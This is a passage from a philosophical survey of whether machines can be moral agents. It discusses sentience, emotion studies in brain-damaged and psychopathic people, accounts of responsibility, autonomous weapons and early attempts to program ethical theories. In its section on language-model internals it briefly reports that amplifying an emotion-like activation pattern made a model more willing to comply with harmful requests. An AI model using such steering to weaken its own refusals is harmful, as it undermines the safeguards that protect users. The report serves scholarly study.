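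Semler concedes that the people in her examples all feel something, so moral understanding might still need a minimum of feeling. Perhaps the nearest thing to a test is a 2006 study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues of twelve people born unable to feel physical pain. These patients rated the pain in verbally described situations much as other people did, but they gave lower ratings than others to videos of injuries that did not show the victim's reaction. They had evidently learned a good deal about pain without feeling it. They could still feel distress and pleasure, so the study does not refute Véliz's claim, but it suggests that someone who lacks an important kind of feeling can still have patchy knowledge of it.

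Véliz's example also limits what her argument predicts. A zombie behaves exactly as a person would, so its behaviour could never reveal a lack of moral understanding. Her claim is therefore about moral competence, which means giving morally appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate, rather than moral performance, which means only giving those answers.

She also has a worry about performance, that a machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. But it is a familiar problem that exceptions are hard to write into rules, and a sentient machine that followed rules would have it too.

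The claim about motivation goes back to David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On his view, someone who believes a child is drowning will jump in only if they also want the child to live, or want something else that jumping in would achieve. The argument against machines adds that a moral judgement must be able to move whoever makes it, that only passions can do this, that passions are felt, and that machines feel nothing. Véliz calls her view Humean.

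Kantians reject Hume's starting point, because they think reason can move people to do their duty whatever they happen to want. The argument against machines also assumes that passions have to be felt, which someone who accepts Hume's starting point can still question. Hume himself wrote that we know calm passions more by their effects than by any feeling. Semler points out that the Humean account popular today defines a desire by its function of combining with beliefs to produce action. A teacher may want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling anything we would call longing. On this definition, a machine that felt nothing could still desire that people be well off.

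Véliz thinks it is misleading to say that an AI system has a "drive" to acquire resources. She takes researchers who say this to mean only that the system is doing what its designers built it to do, perhaps by new means. She adds that if a chess program were morally opposed to chess, it could at least shut itself down in protest. A chess program cannot assess its own goal because it lacks the ability to evaluate, and it is not obvious that feeling would supply that ability.

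### Brain damage, psychopathy and autism

Whether people need emotion to make moral judgements is partly an empirical question. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain that is necessary for normal emotions, especially social ones. According to NEJM Clinician, the comparison groups were twelve people with no brain damage and twelve with damage elsewhere. Participants read hypothetical scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. Some scenarios had no moral content, and others involved moral choices, with or without direct harm to someone.

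The patients were more willing than the others to seriously harm someone in person in dilemmas where the harm would bring about a greater good, such as a version of Wallach's cellar case with the crying baby. But like everyone else, they rejected harm that served only the agent's convenience, such as pushing one's boss off a building.

The patients seem to have kept their knowledge of ordinary moral rules and to have weighed one kind of conflict differently. If all moral judgement depended on normal emotion, they should have had trouble with moral judgements of every kind. Koenigs and colleagues called the pattern abnormally "utilitarian", but "abnormally" here means unusually, and a utilitarian might say the patients were right.

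It is also unclear whether blunted emotion explains the result. *The role of social cognition in decision making* compares it with how these patients played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks like too much emotion. But the game involved real money, while nobody had to act on their answer to a dilemma, so the two tests may not measure the same thing.

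The patients' difficulty may go beyond emotion. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* found that these patients tend to judge attempted and accidental harms by their outcomes and overlook what the person intended. They may struggle to consider anything they cannot currently perceive.

Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, has the opposite effect on judgements about moral dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage approved of harming one person to save others less often than the comparison group did. Skin measurements also showed more emotional arousal in the patients. This fits the idea that emotion turns people against such harm, but it doesn't show whether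 emotion improves their judgements.

Koenigs's six patients all suffered their damage as adults, after years of normal emotional life, so they may have kept moral knowledge that they could not have acquired without emotion. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal damage dated from before they were sixteen months old. Both behaved badly and reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. Two cases are limited evidence, and early damage may disrupt other kinds of learning, but emotion may matter more for acquiring moral judgement than for using it later. It's hard to say what this implies for a language model, which learns from the writing of people who had emotions.

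Véliz bases her argument on psychopaths rather than patients with brain damage. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is right and wrong, but they show no genuine remorse. She takes this as evidence that an intelligent being is not necessarily a moral agent.

Psychologists have used the moral/conventional task, first given to children, to test what psychopaths know about morality. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three agree that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting is wrong even then. In a small early study, James Blair found that psychopaths did not reliably make this distinction and tended to say that breaches of convention were also wrong even when an authority allowed them. A lack of empathy might explain this if it kept them from seeing what was special about harm. Alternatively,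 the offenders might have condemned everything because they wanted to look reformed.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and a healthy comparison group outside prison. They used a forced-choice version of the moral/conventional task to discourage strategic answers. An offender's total psychopathy score was unrelated to how well he distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. This result is evidence against the claim that psychopaths cannot make the distinction, but it leaves open whether they understand why hitting someone differs from breaking a convention or have only learned how other people classify the two.

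*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, while a lack of feeling is more likely to affect judgements about causing distress, so standard tests may miss its effects. If psychopaths do know right from wrong, they fit the Humean picture quite well, because they lack the motive to act on that knowledge. Semler mentions that they may instead be moral agents who choose to act badly, or that their problems may come from the deficits in rational self-government that many of them also have.

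Jeanette Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002). Her argument is philosophical and draws on clinical descriptions and personal accounts. She argued that autistic people may find it hard to imagine themselves in someone else's place and still care a great deal about acting rightly. If so, moral agency does not require empathy. Kennett thought a concern to act on reasons mattered more, which puts her closer to Kant than to Hume.

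However, Semler describes Elisa Aaltola's distinction between cognitive empathy (representing what another person feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). On the account Aaltola uses, autistic people have low cognitive empathy and high affective empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse. She concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy. If she is right about autism, Kennett's examples show that people can be moral with low cognitive empathy, but not that they can be moral without affective empathy. Both arguments generalise about autistic people, who differ a great deal from one another.

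The results of these studies are evidence about the role of emotion in human morality, and they count against simple versions of the Humean claim. But everyone in the studies was conscious, so the results cannot test whether something with no experience could be a moral agent. Véliz makes a similar point about psychopaths, since she holds only that sentience is necessary for moral agency and allows that moral emotions may be necessary too.

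### Moral agency without a mind

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined moral agency without requiring a mind. They counted something as an agent if it is interactive (it and its environment can act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without directly responding to an interaction) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state). An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A hospital program that monitored patients and revised its treatments according to what had worked would qualify if it could cure or kill patients.

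Whether something has these features depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, which is the set of properties an observer chooses to consider. A program may seem adaptable to a user who sees only its answers, while an engineer who can read all of its code may see fixed instructions, including those for learning. Floridi and Sanders therefore want people to state their level of abstraction before they argue about whether something is an agent. They also hold that an agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, but responsible only if it also had the right kind of intentions.

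Véliz objects that a tornado operates without human help, and that this has no bearing on whether it is a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders could answer that a tornado doesn't learn, but Véliz is right that independence alone has little to do with morality. She also rejects their distinction between accountability and responsibility, because she thinks that identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone we can praise or blame. Semler agrees with Floridi and Sanders that a moral agent need not be conscious, but she calls their account highly revisionary and defends her own view using stricter criteria.

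The definition's main drawback is that it separates moral agency from acting for moral reasons. A program could satisfy it without representing any moral consideration. The definition may be useful to someone tracing the source of a harm through a large system, but it doesn't answer Véliz, who was asking a different question.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, argue that the debate between such functional definitions and the standard conception is conceptually confused and has little practical use. They would rather ask how far we should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency.

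### Judging by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, begins with how people treat one another. We don't establish that a colleague has a mind before we blame them. Courts sometimes ask whether a defendant was responsible for his actions, but they cannot inspect his mind for free will, so they reconstruct the events and go by how he appears. Coeckelbergh argues that if responsibility depends on conscious states that nobody can verify in anyone else, it is hard to see how we could ever justifiably ascribe it.

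He therefore introduces the term "virtual moral agency" for the agency we ascribe to others because of how they appear to us. He thinks people are justified in ascribing it to robots to the extent that they appear similar to people. He leaves open what robots really are, and says virtual responsibility should lead at most to virtual blame and punishment.

Coeckelbergh is right that we rely on appearances, but we normally treat them as evidence of facts we can get wrong. A court, for example, can wrongly decide that a defendant knew what he was doing. Torrance (2014) defends a realist view of this kind, on which it is an objective fact whether a being is capable of conscious satisfaction or suffering. On the social-relational view he contrasts it with, this depends on social attribution or consensus. Torrance is mainly concerned with which beings can be wronged, but the contrast also matters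 for agency. If consensus settled who was a moral agent, a society that denied agency to some of its members could not be mistaken about them.

Coeckelbergh can avoid that result because he doesn't say that appearance settles what something really is. But he tells us only when we may treat a machine as a moral agent. A realist will still want to know whether it is one, which is the question Himma and Véliz asked.

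The comparison with other people is also uneven, because we have more than their behaviour to go on. They have bodies like ours and learned to talk about pain much as we did. A language model learned to talk about pain from what people had written, and would probably sound much the same whether or not it felt anything.

### Looking inside language models

Since a model's words are weak evidence of feeling, researchers have also studied what happens inside it. They can find patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, then strengthen or weaken them to see how the model's behaviour changes. In a 2023 paper on "representation engineering", Andy Zou and colleagues found patterns for emotions such as happiness and fear in an open model. When they strengthened the happiness pattern, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests. The pattern was emotion-like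 in that it influenced the model's behaviour as well as its use of emotional words.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews research on whether models can monitor their own states. Models have some ability to estimate what they know, and some models trained to have a particular habit can describe it when asked. In the most direct test, published in 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The most successful model detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials. Fenoglio reports that Lindsey concluded that models have limited introspective awareness, which is highly unreliable and depends on context.

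Some theories of consciousness suggest other structures to look for. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. A workspace-like structure in a language model would make the same piece of information available for reasoning, planning and reporting.

Finding such a structure would be evidence of what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, in which other mental systems can use a state's contents. Semler thinks moral agency plainly requires access consciousness. But a zombie also has it, by definition, and the dispute with Véliz is about phenomenal consciousness.

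Whether the same evidence also supports phenomenal consciousness depends on the philosophical assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted this as a working assumption in 2023, when they drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories and found no strong candidate among the AI systems of the time. Anyone who accepts it should take emotion-like and workspace-like structures in newer models as some evidence of experience. Véliz, who thinks that perhaps only beings with biological bodies can feel, can accept the same experimental results without drawing that conclusion.

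Emotion-like states could still matter to moral judgement even if nobody feels them. A state that made a model give more weight to a person's distress would have one of the effects that compassion has in people. This would weaken the argument that machines must judge badly because they lack feeling, but it would not show that machines understand pain in Véliz's sense.

The philosopher Don Howard is impatient with claims that machines can never have consciousness or feeling. In *Can Machines Become Moral?* (Big Questions Online), he says that people don't really understand their own consciousness, and asks how we know that it isn't just the competence that an advanced machine would have. He adds that Auguste Comte declared in the 1830s that science could never discover the chemical composition of the sun, at about the time others were developing the methods to do so. Comte's mistake is a good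 reason not to be certain that machines will never feel anything. But scientists proved him wrong by using spectroscopy to find out what the sun was made of, and nobody yet has a comparable test for experience.

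## Must a moral agent have its own reasons and answer for its acts?

A machine could have experiences and still only carry out other people's decisions. Some philosophers therefore look beyond experience for the limit on machines. They argue that a moral decision has to belong to whoever makes it, so a moral agent must act for its own reasons, stand by what it did and be a fair target for blame.

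In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues for this with an invented story. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If Adam tells them to stop, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. Zack left no instructions. He was a utilitarian philosopher, but in his own life he often put his family first. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. A friend reminds him of a phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces what a panel of experts would advise. Adam follows its advice and sleeps well.

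Sparrow compares Adam with two other people who take advice. Brian uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage. Charles, whose car is making a funny noise, accepts an engineer's diagnosis without further thought. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they chose sensibly given what they knew. Adam can't console himself this way. Sparrow says any remorse Adam feels later will be about his own decision, not the app's deliberations.

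Sparrow draws two conclusions, both from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. The first is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Nobody else can decide for Adam what to do about his father, whereas anyone could do Brian's sum for him, because the same considerations apply whoever does it. The second is that the force of moral advice depends on the adviser's life. A remark about grief that has no weight printed on a tea towel may carry weight when it comes from someone who has nursed a dying parent.

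Neither conclusion makes ethics a matter of opinion. Sparrow thinks Adam can get the answer wrong, since Adam would have no dilemma if every choice were equally good.

On this account, machines can't give moral advice with any authority, because they have no life history that could show whether they understand what is at stake, and no face or voice to show that they mean it. They also can't act ethically themselves, because nothing they decide is a decision *for them*. Sparrow says this would change only if it made sense to us that guilt might blight a machine's life, or that forgiveness might transform it.

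Adam seems foolish, but it is less clear that the app is to blame. He would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a panel of human ethicists and done what they said. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills explained what is wrong with this kind of deference without mentioning anyone's life history. A person who simply accepts a moral verdict may learn which act is right without understanding why, and so be unable to justify it or judge the next case. An app that explained the considerations until Adam understood why some outweighed others would not have this fault.

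Sparrow accepts that theoretical advice of this sort is equally good from any source, though he thinks it often fails to move anyone. He adds that a machine could advise us only as a book can, which may concede more than he intends. Readers have found wisdom in Ecclesiastes for over two thousand years, though scholars don't know who wrote it. Sparrow could answer that readers assume somebody had lived what the book describes. If so, that assumption can be enough to give words their force, and being able to check the adviser's history matters less.

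### Is all of ethics personal?

Sparrow's account fits Adam and the parent in Wallach's cellar, but it fits some other moral decisions badly. If Adam lets his father die, someone must make another moral decision, which is who will receive the father's organs. Hospitals usually decide this by applying published criteria, such as urgency and medical compatibility. Most people would be alarmed to learn that a surgeon's life history had affected the result. We want judges and benefits officers to be impersonal for the same reason.

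Many of the decisions people want to give to machines are of this kind. Sparrow's examples include deciding whether to foreclose on a mortgage and balancing missed diagnoses against false alarms. He would say that the people who design or use the system make the moral decision, and the machine only carries it out. This is plausible when the machine applies a fixed formula, but less plausible when it has to judge a case nobody foresaw, and people wanted moral machines to handle such cases.

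Philosophers also disagree about the premise. Kantians and utilitarians hold that an act right for one person is right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Peter Winch, who belonged to the same tradition as Gaita, denied this in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965). He discussed Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere has a sailor hanged under naval law while believing him innocent before God. Winch decided that he himself could not have condemned the sailor, but he didn't think it followed that Vere had acted wrongly.

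A Kantian or utilitarian can reply that Vere's character was one of the circumstances, so the same act would be right for anyone with his character in his position. On this view, the right answer can depend on who is deciding, but somebody else could still work it out, and perhaps a machine could too.

Sparrow's premise describes one contested conception of ethics, and he calls his own argument controversial. He challenges anyone who rejects it to explain how ethics can be neither mere opinion nor something like a science. Kantians think they can, because they hold that moral requirements follow from what any rational agent must accept, without observation or experiment. Still, one doesn't have to accept all of Gaita's view to agree that some decisions are personal and that delegating them is a way of failing to face them.

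Sparrow also allows that we could attribute remorse to machines if their expressions and their place in our daily lives justified it, but he suspects it would then be unclear whether they were machines at all. This protects his conclusion that no machine can be moral, but it also weakens it because, if he is right, the conclusion is partly a claim about what we would be willing to call a machine.

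### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues require less of a moral agent than a life history. Their second argument against autonomous weapons grants that a weapon might one day make decisions as good as a human soldier's. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes either a suitable desire and belief, or the attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the act.
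3. Machines can have none of these.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, even when it kills only legitimate targets.
5. So there is a moral objection to deploying it.

They support the first step with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who obeys the laws of war but joins a just war because it lets him kill people of an ethnicity he hates. The other is a sociopath who doesn't appreciate moral reasons at all. Most of us would rather not send either, even if neither ever shot the wrong person. An autonomous weapon is more like the sociopath, since it has no bad motive.

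The argument gives a reason against using such weapons, but Purves and colleagues accept that other reasons can outweigh it. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives a hypothetical example. A soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and selects an inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, while a weapon that cannot use moral reasons does so only 5 per cent of the time. Over a hundred attacks, sending the soldier would mean fifteen more wrongly chosen targets, and it is difficult to see how his better reasons could make up for that. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, similarly argues that deploying autonomous weapons can be morally preferable because real soldiers don't always act ideally.

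The argument also has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. Purves and colleagues accept that a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be a moral improvement in that respect. But they say it would also face an objection that the ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. It is hard to believe that this change would make the people crossing the minefield worse off.

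### What it takes to respond to a reason

The third step is the one that matters for machines in general. Whether it is true depends on what acting for a reason is.

Compatibilists hold that an agent can have free will even if every action has causes. In an influential compatibilist account, *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that an agent has the control that responsibility requires if the process behind an action responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

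We can test whether a process responds to reasons by imagining that it stays the same while the reasons change. An ordinary thief would leave a bicycle alone if he learned that the owner needed it to get to hospital, or at least if he saw a policeman beside it, whereas a kleptomaniac might take it anyway. The process doesn't have to respond every time, or nobody who ignored a good reason would be to blame. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern and be able to act on at least some of them.

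One could run a similar test on a machine. Suppose an autonomous weapon holds its fire when it sees a red cross on a vehicle. If it then fires on an unmarked lorry that is plainly carrying wounded people, it was responding only to the red cross. But suppose it spares the lorry, and also spares wounded people on a handcart, a case unlike any in its training examples. The more such variations it handles well, the stronger the evidence that it is responding to the fact that people are wounded.

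Purves and colleagues could say that even perfect results would show only that the weapon behaved as if it had reasons. Functionalists would disagree, because they define a mental state by its causal role. On their view, if a state made the weapon treat people's wounds as counting against an attack, and affected its other decisions accordingly, that state would be the attitude that Purves and colleagues say is missing.

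Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, takes the functionalist side and compares machines with collective agents. People say that a company intends to close a factory because of how the company is organised and what it does, without supposing that it has a mind beyond those of its staff. Gudmunsen thinks machines can have intentional states in the same way, and that an agent can respond to moral reasons without being conscious.

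But Gudmunsen also requires moral agents to be autonomous, and thinks that artificial agents normally fail to be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. Many of them defer to people for moral answers. Like Adam with his app, such a machine may do the right thing by relying on someone else's judgement.

### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models fail to own what they do. His argument has five steps.

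1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can have commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither of the capacities in step 2.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the one who has it. When someone thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to that person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the display is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models are likewise about things only because people read them that way.

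The title refers to how these models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the text so far is "I promise to", the model might give "help" a probability of 0.6 and "try" 0.3. The next word would then be "help" about six times in ten and "try" about three times in ten. Keshet argues that this random draw varies the output but isn't a choice, and doesn't make anyone the output's author.

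This is true, and compatibilists would agree. But the draw is optional. Keshet mentions that operators can have the program always take the most probable token. Doing so would not change the question of whether the model answers for reasons. If anything in a language model responds to reasons, it is the calculation that sets the probabilities.

Keshet says that this calculation reflects only statistical patterns in language. He describes models as learning to predict the next token of existing text, with sampling used only after training. That fairly describes the first stage of training, but developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't show that models have commitments. But describing the training method doesn't settle what a model has learned to respond to,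 just as a complete description of a person's brain cells and how often they fire wouldn't mention the person's reasons.

Keshet also considers functionalism, and replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because they also care about how states work inside the system. Keshet adds that functional organisation is never enough without intrinsic meaning, but functionalists deny this, so he would need a further argument.

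Keshet's argument is stronger on commitment. He points out that a model may produce a statement that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another. He claims that it has no capacity to reconcile the two. That claim seems too strong, since someone can show a model both statements and ask it to resolve the conflict, but the resolution may not last. A person who promises on Monday to help a friend move house on Saturday knows they are committed until then. A model that has no record of Monday's conversation can neither keep the promise nor knowingly break it.

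Engineers can give a model a memory, and a system that looked up its promises and acted on them would have something closer to commitments. Keshet would presumably answer that storing a promise isn't the same as endorsing it. Endorsing it might involve the process Fischer and Ravizza describe, in which people make the processes behind their actions their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. Whether a machine could see itself that way is unclear, but this question is more definite than whether its states have intrinsic meaning.

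### Characters that nobody chose

People don't choose their original characters, which come from genes, parents and accidents. Anyone who later decides to change does so using the character they already have. Galen Strawson argues from this that nobody is ever ultimately responsible for anything. Someone who thinks people are nonetheless responsible can't exclude machines merely by objecting that developers gave a machine whatever values it has, so its decisions are really theirs.

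The defender of the limit view can say the difference is that nobody planned a child's character in detail, whereas a company may have planned its machine's. Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) contains a well-known thought experiment that tests whether this matters. A goddess who can predict the future assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will perform a particular act thirty years later. He grows up able to think clearly, considers the matter and performs the act for reasons he accepts. If her plan means he isn't responsible, it is hard to see why an exactly similar man would be responsible if his egg had formed without such a plan in the same deterministic world.

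Many compatibilists conclude that both men are responsible, while their opponents conclude that neither is. Either way, having a designer makes no difference by itself. Others hold that an agent's history does matter. Gudmunsen argues that designed systems generally lack autonomy, but that some kinds of design may produce it. Gudmunsen recommends letting artificial organisms evolve, so that they might come to respond to moral reasons without anyone having chosen their values.

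Parents often try hard to give their children particular values, but the children can grow up to examine those values and reject some. A language model in ordinary use can criticise its guidelines, but it can't retrain itself, and its developers can retrain it if they dislike what it does. This difference between today's models and adults is real, but it depends on how companies build and manage their models, so it doesn't show that no machine could own its values.

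### When nobody is fairly to blame

If a machine can't answer for what it does, someone else ought to. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that in some cases nobody can fairly be held responsible. His premise was that people are responsible only for what they can suitably control. Normally, a manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and whoever operates it within those limits takes over the responsibility. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

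Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift system in a tall office building that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Trial-and-error learning also makes some mistakes unavoidable. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

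Sparrow made a similar argument about war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be blamed. The programmers could not have foreseen the attack, the commanding officer did not order it, and the weapon itself can't be meaningfully punished. Since Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

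One could reply that whoever chose to use the machine is responsible, because they knew that it would learn and that nobody could predict everything it would do. Matthias himself allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. The law also often makes dog owners pay when their dog bites someone, even if it had never bitten anyone before. But a careful owner may have to pay without deserving blame. Similarly, even after the law has settled who pays for the harm a machine does, there may be nobody who deserves blame for it.

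*The Soldier's Share* (Schieman) argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for any wrongful killing by autonomous weapons. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends such weapons within just war theory and denies that responsibility is the crucial question. Sparrow's later article is also in tension with his earlier one. In 2021, he said that if a machine faces moral questions its designers or users can't anticipate, one or both of them will become responsible for whatever it does. If so, it's not obvious why his 2007 article didn't hold the programmers or the officer responsible.

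People might also be able to hold machines to account in a limited way. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so engineers should want them to recognise when people are blaming them and respond appropriately. Blame would then serve one of its usual purposes, improving later behaviour. It would not satisfy people who want a wrongdoer to suffer or feel remorse.

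Purves and colleagues point out that there could also be a "merit gap", with nobody to praise when a machine behaves admirably. They find this much less worrying than having nobody to blame, and suspect either that praise and blame work differently or that people are inconsistent about treating machines as agents.

The responsibility gap gives only weak support to the limit view. The question of who answers for a machine's acts arises on the assumption that the machine doesn't, so the gap can't also be evidence that machines could never be answerable. It is a reason for caution about where to use learning machines, whether or not their moral judgement is good.

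### Building a machine that one's own theory forbids

Even if engineers could build a moral agent with its own reasons, it might be wrong to do so. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens challenged machine ethicists to find a moral theory that a machine can follow and that also permits people to build the machine.

In 2009, he argued that Kant's theory fails this test. Leaving aside whether anyone could program Kant's test, a machine that really governed itself by moral principles would be a rational agent. Its makers, having built it to serve their purposes, would have broken Kant's rule against treating such agents merely as means, so a consistent Kantian machine would have to judge that creating it was wrong.

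In "Out of Character" (2012), Tonkens extended the argument to virtue ethics, which Wallach and Allen had considered promising for machines. *Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto, 2023) illustrates the problem with Tonkens's example of a robot clown. The clown is kind to its audience and generous to its human colleagues, and sometimes invents new acts. But nobody will let it resign, because then building it would have been pointless. A courageous robot soldier can't leave the army either. If these machines have the autonomy that virtue requires, their position is close to slavery, and a virtuous engineer would not put them in it.

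Tonkens thinks that making robots less autonomous to avoid the problem would abandon the goal of machine ethics. Developers could also give a robot some say in its purpose, but he doubts that they intend to. He acknowledges that there may be a way to build moral machines that meets his challenge.

The problem does not arise for every theory. A utilitarian can approve of building robot clowns if doing so has the best consequences, including any for the robots. But the theory that most easily permits the project also requires the most calculation, which is awkward for machine ethics.

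Okamoto defends virtuous robots by arguing that their virtues would differ from ours. On Aristotle's view, people need virtues to live well themselves. Robots would instead have "virtual virtues", stable traits that aim at the well-being of the people their actions affect. A good hammer isn't morally good, because its purpose is only to drive in nails. But Okamoto thinks a robot can be both excellent and ethically good if its purpose includes treating people well. Confining such a robot to one job doesn't wrong it, since it isn't seeking its own happiness. Tonkens's objection would hold only if the robot were also a moral patient, something that others can wrong.

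This is a reasonable account of what designers want, and it suits functional morality well, but it seems weaker when applied to soldiers. Okamoto says that a robot soldier's courage can count as virtual courage if it is useful to the robot's colleagues, but the robot's actions also affect the people it shoots. If their well-being counts equally, it isn't clear how often a virtuous robot would fire. If only its own side counts, a robot could show virtual courage while fighting for an unjust invasion. Aristotle could reply that courage requires good judgement about what is worth fighting for, and Okamoto does want robots to judge well in every situation. But a robot that judged well might refuse to fight, and its owners would have to decide whether to let it.

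Okamoto's reply also depends on robots having no well-being, and designers can't ensure that by giving them other goals. People have bred working dogs to be useful to humans, but they can still wrong a dog. This worry might not arise for a machine that merely weighed harms and duties. But a machine with the commitments Keshet requires, and a life that guilt could ruin, would be much closer to a full moral agent, so its makers would have less right to keep it as a clown.

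## What happened when ethical theories were programmed?

Programmers have been trying to write ethical theories into machines for more than twenty years. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases and related work, and found 49 papers describing 48 machines. The 48 include designs as well as working programs, because a paper could qualify by describing a system in enough detail to build it.

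Two philosophers and a computer scientist then classified the machines by ethical theory. After several rounds, they still couldn't agree about four of the papers, even though a program has to be explicit about what it does. No ethical theory contains everything a program needs, so programmers have to add something of their own, and the result may no longer clearly belong to the theory they started with.

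Some of these additions contribute to ethics, because there is a reason to accept them apart from the need to make a program run, and the repair view depends on additions of this kind. Others are stipulations, where the programmer needed a number or a definition and picked one.

### Jeremy and the utilitarian sum

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with utilitarianism, the ethical theory that looks most like a calculation. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy, which applies a version of Bentham's utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and displeasure. The user lists the available actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure, scored from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and one of three likelihoods,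 scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies each person's two scores, adds up the results for each action, and recommends the action with the highest total.

An example in Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* helps show what this leaves out. A man has promised to clean his elderly parents' gutters today. As he is about to leave, a friend whose car has broken down calls to ask for a lift, and reminds him that he owes her a favour.

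Jeremy might handle the case as follows, using invented scores. Cleaning the gutters will very likely please each parent somewhat and displease the friend somewhat, so the total is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8. Fetching the friend will very likely please her a great deal, which is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, but each parent has a 0.5 chance of being somewhat displeased, which subtracts 1.0 and leaves 0.6. Jeremy therefore recommends cleaning the gutters. If "very pleasurable" counted for 3 instead of 2, it would recommend fetching the friend. Bentham's theory gives no basis for choosing between these numbers, so the programmer has to stipulate the scale, and in a close case that choice decides the answer. The calculation also leaves out the promise and the favour.

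Jeremy runs without difficulty, but only because the user lists the options and predicts their effects. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same information, since it would calculate strictly and without favouritism. They reject the theory anyway, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. This is a standard objection that can be found without programming the theory.

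### Ross's missing rule

Ross's theory accounts for the promise and the favour because its seven duties include fidelity and gratitude. The other five are reparation, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. Ross left the weighing of these duties to intuition, so Anderson and colleagues worry that people can justify whatever they feel like doing by declaring that the duty that supports it is the strongest.

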